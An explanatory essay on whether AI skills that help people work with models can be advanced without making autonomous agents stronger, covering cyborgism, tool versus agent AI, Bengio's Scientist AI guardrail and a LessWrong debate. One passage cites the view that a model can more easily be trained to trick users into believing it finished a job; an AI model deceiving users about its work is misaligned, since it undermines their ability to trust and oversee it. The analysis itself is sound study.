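# Which AI skills mainly help people, which mainly help autonomous systems, and whether the first can be advanced without the second

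## What it means for a skill to serve a person or an autonomous system

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do coding tools that read a company's files, change them and run the result. Someone can work through a problem with a model, steering and checking along the way, or hand the problem over and come back for the answer. Clear explanations and well-chosen questions seem to matter mostly when a person is working with the model, while the ability to keep at a job for hours or catch its own mistakes seems to matter mostly when the model is working alone.

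AI developers and forum writers disagree about whether developers could advance the skills AI needs to work with people while the skills it needs to work alone lag behind. Some of the disagreement comes from words that have more than one meaning.

### Assistance, autonomous operation and agents

Assistance means using a model while a person steers the work and judges the result. Autonomous operation means having a model carry a task through many steps with no person involved until the end, or at all. The same model can be used either way. Suppose an online shop's checkout sometimes charges a customer twice. A programmer can paste the error log into a chat window, try what the model suggests and report back. Or she can give the model access to the code and have it fix the problem on its own.

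To get anything done while its user is away, a model has to be an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, such as a terminal or a browser, over many steps. The word has no settled meaning, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers and companies use it, found that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes Claude, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a plainer definition, which counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The plainer definition suits the question here better because defining agents as independent would exclude those that work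 alongside a person, as they often do in practice.

"Autonomy" is harder to define than "agent". Lassiter and Bent treat it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision about how far the developer means the agent to run without its user. It describes five levels, each defined by the user's role. In the checkout case, the programmer as operator directs the search herself and occasionally asks the agent for a suggestion. As collaborator she splits the work with it, and as consultant she comments on its plan and answers its questions. As approver she signs off on what it proposes, and as observer she watches. Only the observer level counts as autonomous operation. The other four are assistance, though the approver level only weakly qualifies.

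On this view, a strong agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. Feng and colleagues also give the example of a weak agent with a lot of autonomy, which can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching. Anthropic similarly calls autonomy a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. So a model can be more or less persistent, but its autonomy also depends on what people let it do.

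Most real use falls somewhere between serving a person and serving an autonomous system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing something broken was the main purpose of 26% of them. Overall, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had about four exchanges, and the model took around ten actions per instruction. These percentages are estimates, because a model attributed the decisions by reading the transcripts. In a repair session, for example, the programmer might decide that double charges must stop and that refunds can wait, while the agent makes most of the decisions about the code.

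### The eight skills

The human-facing set has four skills. Explanation is the ability to tell a person why something is so, in terms they can use. In the checkout case, the model tells the programmer that the payment request sometimes times out after the bank has taken the money, and the code then sends the request again.

A model expresses calibrated uncertainty when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to the repeated request being the cause. If it assigns 70% to each of a hundred diagnoses, about seventy should be correct.

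Clarifying questions are for underspecified tasks, where the request leaves out something the model needs to know to do what the person wants. For example, "Stop the double charges" leaves open whether the shop also wants to refund customers who have already paid twice. A model with this skill asks the shop before issuing any refunds.

Legible reasoning is text that a model produces on the way to an answer and that a person can follow and check, such as which log entries the model looked at, which causes it ruled out, and why. It is easy to confuse with an explanation, which the model writes for the reader, usually once it has an answer. The model might produce its reasoning with no reader in mind.

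The other four are the autonomy skills. Persistence is carrying on through many steps and setbacks until the task is finished. After three fixes fail, the model builds a test copy of the shop where it can trigger the fault on demand, while a less persistent model would hand back a half-finished patch. Self-monitoring is keeping track of whether the work is on course. Forty commands in, the model notices that it has been editing an old copy of the payment file that the live shop no longer uses. Error recovery is getting back to a sound state after something has gone wrong. Here, the model restores the old copy, finds the file the shop does use and makes the change there.

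Unsupervised goal pursuit means turning an aim into a series of steps and taking them without a person choosing among them. For example, a model told to "stop the double charges" finds the fault, writes a fix, tests it, deploys it and checks the next morning's payments. Lassiter and Bent list autonomy separately from goal-directed behaviour, which is the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, but unsupervised goal pursuit requires both.

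This sorting is based on first appearances. A 70% confidence estimate that helps the programmer decide whether to test the diagnosis could also help an agent make that decision without her. The programmer also loses time when the model she is using fails to notice its mistakes.

### Differential technological development

People sort skills this way because of an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others, such as by developing vaccines and diagnostics before biological weapons. He included intelligence augmentation,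 which makes people smarter individually or collectively, among the technologies to speed up. Someone who applies the idea to AI treats the skills that help people like vaccines, and autonomy as the danger to slow down.

It is hard to tell which technologies should be brought forward. Bostrom included superintelligence because he thought it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would say so today, and gives other cases in which thoughtful people confidently disagree. A brain-computer interface might put people on a more equal footing with future AI, or it might give companies and governments power over individuals. Later work on differential technological development puts more emphasis on timing. Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, propose managing the relative timing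 of technologies across a whole portfolio, including AI, but concede that this is useful only where someone can anticipate the effects and has the means to intervene. For AI skills, anticipating the effects is the hard part. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless trusted countries make them, and a human-facing skill could turn out to be neutral in this sense.

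### Use, transfer and lag

The claim that a skill "serves people" can be about whom it helps when a model uses it, what else improves when a developer trains it, or whether autonomy ends up lagging behind the skills that help people. Arguments often switch between these questions, but answering one does not settle the others.

Whom a skill helps in use depends on how it changes two success rates. *A* is the share of tasks that succeed when a person works with the model, and *U* is the share that the model completes unsupervised. There is an asymmetry in use when adding the skill raises one rate more than the other. The two rates can differ a good deal on the same material. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how accurately models answered test questions alone with how accurately people answered them with the model's help. People using OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions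 and better on 15%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. One reason is that people passed on the question almost word for word and submitted the model's answer, as a solo test assumes, in only 34% of the conversations.

So both rates can be measured, and a good score alone does not guarantee an equally good result with a person. But the experiment does not measure the asymmetry of any one skill, because GPT-4o and Llama differ in nearly everything. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare one model with and without the skill, such as a model that may ask questions and the same model told not to.

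Transfer occurs when training aimed at one skill also improves another. Training a model to explain faults in payment code may also improve its understanding of that code, and the improvement remains even when nobody wants an explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, raises the same worry about building AI capabilities for defence, which may also speed up offensive capabilities. Its example is a tool that detects software vulnerabilities, which may also help an attacker find and exploit them. That example concerns use rather than transfer, since the attacker uses the tool as it stands. It would be transfer if work on the detector also produced a model that was better at writing attacks.

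A skill can mainly help people when it is used, even if training a model in it also improves autonomous operation. Asking a question, for example, is useless to an agent with nobody to ask. But training a model to notice what a request leaves out might also make it better at filling the gap by itself, and that ability would transfer to autonomous operation.

Autonomous capability can lag in two ways. Relative lag means that it grows by less than assistance does. Absolute lag means that it arrives later than it would have if people had spent their effort differently. Both concern what models can do, which is easily confused with what people let them do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. It estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%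 success. In early 2026 Anthropic compared that estimate with how long Claude Code actually worked without stopping, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. The company warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's measures how long the task would take a person and the other measures elapsed time. It still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. Users could close that gap by changing their settings, without any new training, so a developer who wants autonomy to lag cannot rely on it.

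### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a coding model fixes 60% of a set of bugs when it works with a programmer and 40% when it works unsupervised, a gap of 20 points. Its developer spends a year on a human-facing skill, such as explanation. Afterwards the model fixes 72% of the bugs with a programmer and 43% unsupervised.

Assistance gained 12 points and autonomy gained 3, so the gap grew from 20 points to 29, which is a relative lag. But autonomy would not have gained those 3 points if the developer had done nothing. Suppose the same year's effort, put into an autonomy skill such as error recovery, would have raised unsupervised success to 49%. Compared with that alternative, the explanation project leaves autonomy 6 points lower, which is an absolute lag. If unsupervised success then rose by 6 points a year on either path, the delay would be one year.

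The 3-point gain might come from use, if writing out an explanation helps the model find the fault even with no reader, or from transfer, if the training improved its grasp of code in general. The success rates alone cannot distinguish the two. The developer could forbid the trained model to write explanations and test it again. A fall back to 40% would point to use, and a score that stayed at 43% would point to transfer.

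The two camps could accept every number in the example and still disagree, because they often mean different things by lag. People who think the human-facing skills can go ahead tend to look at the gap of 29 points. They value a period in which a programmer with a model does clearly better than the model alone, because that gives a reason to keep her involved. Sceptics tend to ask whether capable autonomous systems will arrive any later, and they notice that 43 is more than 40.

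The gap in percentage points between assisted and autonomous success also has weaknesses as a measure of safety. It is 29 points when the rates are 72% and 43%, and still 29 when they are 95% and 66%, although the model is then fixing two in three bugs without supervision. Near the top, the gap can shrink simply because assisted success cannot exceed 100%.

The absolute lag depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The 6 points are measured against a year spent on error recovery. If the team would instead have worked on image generation and left the coding model unchanged, the right comparison is with 40%, and the explanation project has raised autonomous bug-fixing by 3 points.

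## The case that skills for working with people can be advanced ahead of autonomy

People who think assistance can advance ahead of autonomy argue that a model is good at whatever its developer trained it for, and that developers have lately put most of their effort into models that work alone. They expect that redirecting this effort to working with people would produce much better assistance and only slightly better agents. Some would leave planning and goals to the user, and others would build a system that has no goals and only answers questions.

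### Leaving the goals to a person

In 2023 a proposal called cyborgism began to circulate among researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its proponents wanted to use language models to speed up alignment research, but they distrusted the obvious method of handing the models larger and larger parts of a researcher's job. Models at the time did this poorly because they drifted off topic and had no lasting goals. The proponents argued that fixing those faults would mean gradually building an autonomous agent.

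"Cyborgism" proposes leaving the model's faults in place and having a person make up for them. The person would preferably work with a base model, which has learned to continue a text but has not had the later training that turns it into a chat assistant. With an interface called Loom, the user generates several continuations of the same passage, keeps the promising one, cuts the rest and generates again from there. In the checkout case, the programmer would type "The double charges could come from" instead of asking for a fix, read a dozen continuations, drop the ones she knows to be wrong and carry on from the best. The "cyborg" is the user and the model together. The model writes most of the words, but unlike in other ways of working with AI, the user does all the steering.

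The proponents of cyborgism admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdotal, and one of them said that GPT-3 had not been much direct help with alignment research, even after months of intensive work with it. They also doubted that usefulness can easily be separated from agency, and gave the example of a missile. Its designer can improve the shape and the aim, but wind limits accuracy, and beyond that limit the way to do better is to put a guidance computer on board. Developers of cyborgist tools face a similar temptation to add autonomy, because users' choices about which branches to keep or cut are a record of good steering, and a developer could train a model on that record to steer itself.

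Speed adds to the temptation to automate the person's part. If that part takes half of the working time, even an infinitely fast model can only double the pace, and if it takes a tenth, the limit is tenfold. As the model gets faster, the person's part makes up a larger share of the remaining time.

### Tools that need an expert

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, make a related case that isn't based on concern about agents taking over. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, which do a job without oversight, from collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, which are useful only to someone with the relevant expertise. They argue that people build AI for automation in fields where full automation is out of reach, and that a tool that tries and fails to replace an expert also works badly as an aid to one.

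Their main example is an experiment in which radiologists used CheXpert, a diagnostic AI that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. On average, its predictions did not improve their performance. They often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure, and because it offered little transparency, they could not tell when to trust it. The tool was good at reading scans but lacked a way to discuss disagreements, which is roughly what the human-facing skills provide.

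Aviation gives supporters of this view a clearer contrast between automating a task and helping a person do it. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over, the autopilot disengaged as designed, and a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand lost control of a sound aircraft. A heads-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while she flies the plane herself. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than with automatic landing systems.

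The heads-up display is the best evidence in the essay that someone can improve a tool for people without making the machine better at acting alone. But it is an awkward model for AI, because the display cannot fly a plane, while a language model that can explain a fault in payment code can usually edit the code as well.

Another of Autor and Manyika's arguments does carry over. An automation tool has to work nearly all the time, since nobody would put up with an elevator that regularly stuck between floors, while a collaboration tool can make many errors and still be useful if its user can catch them. A model that diagnoses payment faults correctly 70% of the time is dangerous if it deploys its own fixes but useful if a programmer checks them. So assistance becomes worth having at a lower level of ability than autonomy does. But this advantage comes from how much error people will tolerate,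 not from any difference in training, and it disappears once models are reliable enough. Autor and Manyika expected that AI would not be ready to replace whole experts for most of the next decade, and they still concluded that both automation and collaboration should be pursued.

### A model that can interrupt

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab presented an attempt to train models for collaboration. Its *Interaction Models* argues that AI laboratories often treat autonomous work as a model's most important capability, and so build models and interfaces that make it hard for people to stay involved. The company says that in most real work, users cannot specify everything they want at the start and walk away, but they are pushed out because "the interface has no room for them". As evidence, it quotes another developer's documentation for a frontier model, which said that the model's benefits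 were less clear when people used it hands-on and that long-running autonomous set-ups drew out more of its coding ability.

Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* gives another reason to think people will stay useful even as models improve. Chess and mathematics suit autonomous AI because the goal is fixed, anyone can state it, and nothing relevant is hidden. A shopkeeper rearranging her shelves has several shifting goals and uses knowledge that nobody has written down. If that is right, she would still be needed however intelligent models became, because intelligence alone would not give them her goals or knowledge. The argument is more convincing for shops than for software, where an agent can read much of the relevant knowledge in files.

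Most chat systems take turns with the user. The model receives no input while the user is typing or talking, and while it is answering, it cannot detect that she has changed her mind. Voice products hide this with a separate component that detects pauses to determine when the speaker has finished. That component is far less intelligent than the model.

The company's interaction model divides time into 200-millisecond slices called micro-turns. In each slice the model takes in sound, video and text and produces an equal length of output. The blogger Sean Goedecke explains that this output is mostly silence while the user talks, but the model can start speaking at any slice. The model therefore learns in training when to speak as well as what to say. Suppose the programmer is sharing her screen and says that the bank always rejects a repeated request. The model could interrupt to point out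 that the log shows two accepted payments, before she spends ten minutes building on the mistake.

A fifth of a second is too short for hard thinking, so the interaction model sends the whole conversation to a background model, which reasons, searches and uses tools while the conversation continues. As results arrive, the interaction model brings them up at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

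Goedecke says that switching between listening and speaking in tiny chunks is not new, since systems such as Moshi already do it. The company cites the same systems but says they were smaller models built for speed, and that it is the first to combine strong interactivity with strong intelligence.

Its own results, in which "thinking" means how much a system may reason before it replies, mostly support that claim:

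| System | Delay before replying, in seconds (FD-bench v1) | Interactivity (FD-bench v1.5) | Intelligence and instruction-following (Audio MultiChallenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' interaction model | 0.40 | 77.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 0.57 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 0.94 | 45.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal thinking | 1.18 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
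| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest thinking | 1.63 | 47.8 | 48.5 |

FD-bench v1.5 plays recorded speech to a model and scores how it handles interruptions, a listener's "uh-huh", the user talking to somebody else, and background voices. The interaction model leads the next best system by 23.5 points. On Audio MultiChallenge, it beats every system that answers without long thinking and trails the top-scoring system, which does use long thinking, by 5.1 points.

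The rivals' rows in the table are more informative than the winner's about whether one skill can improve without the other. Moving GPT-Realtime-2.0 from minimal thinking to its highest level raised its Audio MultiChallenge score by 10.9 points and its interactivity score by 1. With more thinking, Gemini gained 9.3 points on Audio MultiChallenge and lost 8.8 on interactivity. More reasoning evidently does not produce good timing by itself. However, the extra thinking happens while the system is running and slows its replies, which is bound to hurt its score on a test of timing. These results therefore don't show whether *training* a model to reason better would leave its timing unchanged.

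The table also doesn't show that people get more done. The speech is recorded, so no person takes part, and the test measures neither assisted success nor unsupervised success. The company also designed or adapted other tests, such as counting push-ups aloud from a video, and says no existing rival can perform meaningfully on them. Those tests show that it built something new, but the company chose them itself.

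### A system that answers and does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue against the industry's rush towards general-purpose agents. They propose separating the skills by design, with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and does not act in it.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that would account for the data and judges how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers questions by consulting all the theories, weighted by their probability, instead of betting on the likeliest:

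P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose the double charges happen either because the shop's code resends requests after a timeout (probability 0.7) or because customers press the button twice (0.3). The programmer asks whether switching off the automatic resend will end the double charges. The chance is 95% if the first theory is true and 5% if the second is, so the system answers 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. A system that simply adopted the first theory would have answered 95%. Such overconfidence is one of the dangers Bengio and colleagues want to remove. For the same reason, they would have the system treat human writing as evidence about what people say, which it must explain, rather than as truths to repeat.

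So a Scientist AI would be built around two of the skills for working with people, explanation and calibrated uncertainty, and would not pursue goals unsupervised. Human researchers would choose the questions and run the experiments.

Proponents of cyborgism had already objected to systems of this kind, which they called oracles. They argued that answering hard questions well takes most of the same abilities as acting well, so research on a powerful oracle brings powerful agents closer even if the oracle itself is safe. Bengio and colleagues hold that an agent needs goals and some means of affecting the world as well as intelligence, and that a developer can withhold the first two. Both claims can be true, because withholding goals from one system may make that system safe, while the knowledge of how to build its intelligence remains available to anyone who wants to add goals.

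The Scientist AI proposal itself includes using the system as a guardrail for agents, since other people may build agents regardless. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. For example, an agent about to refund every customer who seems to have paid twice might be stopped by an estimated 8% chance that it would refund the wrong people. This makes the agent safer, but it also lets the shop leave it alone for longer. The same kind of estimate can also be used to choose actions. Someone could ask the Scientist AI which of ten possible actions is most likely to end the double charges, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. The honest question-answering system and a short loop of ordinary code would then form an agent.

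It is hard to judge how much this matters, because the paper sets out a research plan and there was no full-scale Scientist AI to test. The paper separates explanation from agency more sharply than any other proposal, but so far only as a design.

### What the case takes for granted

All of these proposals assume that what a model is good at depends on what its developer trains, which is clearly true up to a point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model a quarter the size of the company's larger Inkling. The small model got two more weeks of training on agentic coding. It did better than the large one on reasoning and agentic coding, but worse on breadth of knowledge and factual accuracy. The extra training does not explain the whole pattern, because the company also changed the small model's data and training recipe.

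Autonomy has also got ahead of conversation in one model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and improvement "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company lists among the model's limitations that it is not fully optimised for conversational interfaces. This suggests that conversation could get ahead of autonomy too, but it doesn't show that the two sets of skills are independent. The company also says that the new model follows instructions better, considers changes more carefully and checks its work without being asked, all of which would also help a programmer working with it. By its developer's account, then, training for long solo work seems to have made the model a better assistant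 as well.

The claim that developers have put little effort into collaboration is too broad. They have spent years training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but they have neglected working with people while a task is under way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) says that research has put interactivity second to intelligence and autonomy. It asks for ways to steer an agent live during a long task, because current agents are optimised to get through such tasks without human feedback. Each grant is $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI and fits the claim of neglect.

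Neglected skills are usually easy to improve, and a 23.5-point lead from a company little more than a year old suggests that was true here. But the neglect may also mean that customers would rather pay to have a task done for them than to get better help doing it themselves. In that case, a developer that shifts its effort towards collaboration gives up revenue while its competitors keep working on agents.

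Forecasting further complicates the case for advancing skills for working with people ahead of autonomy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* says that the best AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on geopolitics and current affairs. Mantic, which builds such systems, adds that the most successful ones have used general models that, to its knowledge, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. Forecasting is therefore a valuable skill that has had little direct attention, which an optimist would find encouraging, but its progress so far presumably came from general ability, which also makes agents stronger.

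The last assumption is that some skills are of little use without a person. Mainly the collaboration proposals make this assumption, because the explanations and probabilities that the Scientist AI provides have obvious uses inside an agent. The best candidate for such a skill is knowing when to interrupt someone. An agent working alone in a terminal has nobody to interrupt, so the skill could raise a programmer's success with the model without changing the model's success when unsupervised.

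Only part of this skill is specific to working with people. Thinking Machines Lab itself points out that robots and self-driving cars also have to perceive and act continuously in real time. A delivery robot doesn't need to know when it is polite to interrupt someone, but most of its job is watching a stream of events and acting at the right moment. A person can also be present without being in charge. An AI that phones strangers to sell insurance needs excellent conversational timing, and it could make a thousand calls a day unsupervised. The person on the line would not be steering the work or judging the result, so this is autonomous operation, and better timing would directly improve it. The assumption therefore holds for timing in a coding session or a design meeting, but not for timing in general.

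### Thinking Machines Lab also builds agents

A sceptic will say that Thinking Machines Lab, which has the strongest case for collaboration, does not practise it. Its interaction model hands long work to a background agent. In the announcement, the company calls agentic intelligence "an essential capability" and says it means to push this to the frontier. *Inkling* (2026), which introduced the company's first model with openly downloadable weights (the numbers learned in training), lists agentic tasks among those the model was trained on. By November, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a model small enough for a laptop did best on long agentic work.

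The background agent also does much of the hard work. On BigBench Audio, a test in which models answer spoken questions, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background agent. Releasing the collaborative half without the autonomous half would lower the score on that test by 20.8 points.

The company could fairly reply that it never promised to hold autonomy back. It wants interactivity to "scale alongside intelligence", and it says machines should do whatever they can do reliably on their own. It aims to keep people involved by letting them steer the work as it happens, so that the programmer can correct a long repair halfway through instead of inspecting it at the end. That aim is coherent. Live steering would turn some autonomous use into assistance, but the agent would still be at least as capable as before when nobody is steering.

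The objection therefore leaves the claim about neglect intact, but it makes the company's record weaker evidence that autonomy can lag behind assistance. The company asserts that "the same training that makes the model smarter makes it a better collaborator", which is close to what sceptics of separation believe. At most, its record supports a relative lag in live conversation, where assistance improved quickly because it started from so little. It gives no reason to think that capable agents will arrive any later. A proper test would take one base model, train one copy for interaction and another for long solo work, and measure both copies with and without people. The interaction model and Inkling-Small are the same size, with 276 billion parameters of which 12 billion are active at a time, but the company built them for different purposes, and equal size does not make them copies of one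 model.

### Sorting by application instead

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, avoids some of these difficulties in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* by sorting systems according to their purpose, not their skills. The proposal would give an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train large models for other purposes, under audits. Governments would also use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and rapid education.

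The advantage is that a regulator can ask what a product does without first deciding whether explanation is a human-facing skill. But the skills are still hard to separate within a product, because an AI tutor that can explain machine learning to a government minister has learned a good deal of machine learning. Forethought acknowledges this problem, describing it as the risk that third parties could fine-tune a permitted model (train it further on their own material) until it has prohibited capabilities. It thinks the benefits of helpful AI could still justify somewhat more risk from dangerous AI.

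Fine-tuning is also central to Thinking Machines Lab's plan for keeping people in charge, because the company wants every organisation to be able to train a model on its own knowledge and values. To show how easy fine-tuning has become, it asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it and evaluated the result.

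## The case that the same skills make autonomous systems stronger

Most supporters of advancing AI skills that assist people admit that some of the work would also help agents. Their critics think it would help agents a great deal, and that successful assistance products would attract money that speeds up autonomy too. If the critics are right, a developer trying to help people could make capable agents arrive sooner.

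### An exchange on LessWrong

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas posted a list of research projects on gradual disempowerment to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Gradual disempowerment is the danger that people lose influence because the economy and governments stop needing them, even if no AI system ever seizes power. One entry on the list covers AI that complements people. Douglas thought the world was heading for agents that replace them, and he suggested benchmarks that score a person and a model working together. Developers compete on benchmarks, so a good one would push them towards models that work well with people. He also wanted more interfaces like Cursor, a code editor with a model built in, for other kinds of work. He said developers had held back because tests with users are expensive, and because it is harder to train a model to ask questions where appropriate than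 to train one to trick the user into thinking it has done the job.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he did not understand why this would help, since full automation would presumably still arrive quickly. At best, it would come a bit later or people would get more out of AI beforehand. Douglas agreed that full automation was the likely end, but thought the period in which a person with an AI outperforms the AI alone was especially valuable and wanted to lengthen it. He also thought developers aim at general agents because they are an easy and natural target, and that better ideas about what else to build would "suck some energy out of" that effort.

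Greenblatt doubted this. The best way to give people more help, he wrote, is probably to "drive forward general capabilities which will transfer to both". He thought work on assistance might draw some researchers away from general capability, but it would also increase overall investment in AI, and any delay to autonomy would be minor. He did see value in the related idea of getting more use out of weak models before dangerous ones arrive, but for a different danger, AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them.

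Douglas conceded that he could "totally see" Greenblatt being right about the delay, and wished someone would think it through in detail. He had raised the same worry earlier in the thread, citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt added that the economy already heavily rewards work on assistance. He did not consider Cursor, Douglas's model for a good interface, a positive development.

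Whether Douglas's plan delays autonomy depends on two quantities that neither of them estimated: the share of effort that moves from agents to assistance, and the growth in total effort. Suppose developers spend 100 units of effort a year, 60 on agents and 40 on assistance, and a popular new benchmark leads them to split it evenly. If the total stays at 100, agents get 50 units and progress more slowly. If better assistance also attracts new money and the total grows to 130, agents get 65 units, more than the original 60. Growth of 20% or more would cancel the delay.

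Other commenters under Greenblatt's post argued about how easily effort can be redirected. One had co-written *The Intelligence Curse*, which also warns that people lose power when their labour loses its value. He estimated that culture explains closer to 50% than 5% of the race towards general-purpose agents, and he thought computer interfaces would be meaningfully worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived. That example suggests that a few determined people can improve assistance, but it does not show that they can slow agents down.

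Another commenter thought that the race had little to do with culture, because nearly all the value of automation comes from automating the last part of a job. If an agent handles 90% of a job, the employer saves almost nothing, because somebody still has to be there for the rest. For example, a shop whose agent fixes nine in ten checkout faults still has to pay a programmer to be on call. Autor and Manyika took much the same fact as a reason to build tools for collaboration in the meantime, but it gives an investor who expects agents to handle the last 10% soon a reason to keep funding them.

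### How each skill reaches an agent

Greenblatt did not spell out how work on the human-facing skills would strengthen an agent. There is a plausible route for each of them.

Calibration helps an agent decide when to stop. At every step the agent can act, gather more evidence or give up, and the right choice depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct fix to the checkout saves the shop $1,000 and a wrong one costs $4,000. If *p* is the chance that the fix is correct, deploying it pays on average when 1,000*p* is greater than 4,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.8. An agent that correctly gives the fix a 70% chance of working will run another test. An overconfident agent that gives the same fix a 95% chance will deploy it and lose the shop $500 on average.

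Calibrated doubt could help an agent working alone on a long task more than it helps a person. Suppose an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. It finishes about 36% of its tasks. If calibrated doubt lets it catch and repair half of its errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and it finishes about 60%. Now suppose the agent works with a programmer who already catches and repairs four in five of its errors. Together they finish about 82% of tasks without calibrated doubt, and about 90% if the model's doubts also halve the errors she misses. The skill raises the unsupervised rate by nearly three times as many percentage points as the assisted rate, because the programmer already catches most of the errors. These figures are invented, and only experiments can show whether real agents act on their doubts in this way.

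Clarifying questions let a model finish a job alone that would otherwise need a person. "Stop the double charges" is unsafe to hand over because it leaves out what to do about refunds. Once the model has asked, and the programmer has answered that it should refund everyone who paid twice since March, it can do the rest without her. One good question at the start can therefore allow hours of unsupervised work. An agent with nobody to ask can use the same skill to notice that the refund instructions are missing and look up the shop's policy.

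Explanations and legible reasoning make work easier to check, and people delegate what they can easily check. One commenter on Greenblatt's post estimated that a complex program might take ten hours to write, about an hour to check and a few minutes to run. He offered this as a reason to think that people could supervise systems more intelligent than themselves. But if clearer reasoning cuts the hour to ten minutes, a programmer can check six programs in the time one used to take, and each gets less of her attention. By itself, this changes only what people let the model do. Its abilities change too if the developer uses the easier checking in training, because work that is easy to check is also easy to grade, so the developer can train on longer tasks than its graders could previously assess.

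All of these skills also depend on understanding what the user wants. To choose a useful explanation, a model needs to know what the programmer is trying to achieve, and to choose a useful question, it needs to know which mistakes she would mind. The same knowledge lets it choose the next step for her. One of Greenblatt's own favoured proposals would give everyone an AI representative that advises them on their interests, warns them when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, and pursues those interests directly when they tell it to. Getting better at advising people would also make this system better at acting for them.

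### The older argument about tools and agents

People had a similar dispute about "tool AI" before chatbots. Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in the early 2010s, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described a tool as a program that works out which action would best achieve some aim and summarises the result for a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. He concluded that programmers could nearly always choose the safer version of the second step. The cyborgists' objection to oracles applies here too, because the calculation that both versions share is often most of the difficulty. In the checkout example, finding the change that will stop the double charges is hard and applying it is easy. When a robot arm grips an object, though, the action itself is the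 hard part.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to win out over tools. The economic one is that people want results rather than advice on how to get them, and that a person in the loop eventually becomes the slowest or least reliable part. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the program and won by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and eventually people were left only with preparing openings. The period that Douglas wants to lengthen therefore lasted roughly a decade in chess. It may last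 longer in work with shifting goals and unwritten knowledge than it did in a game with fixed rules.

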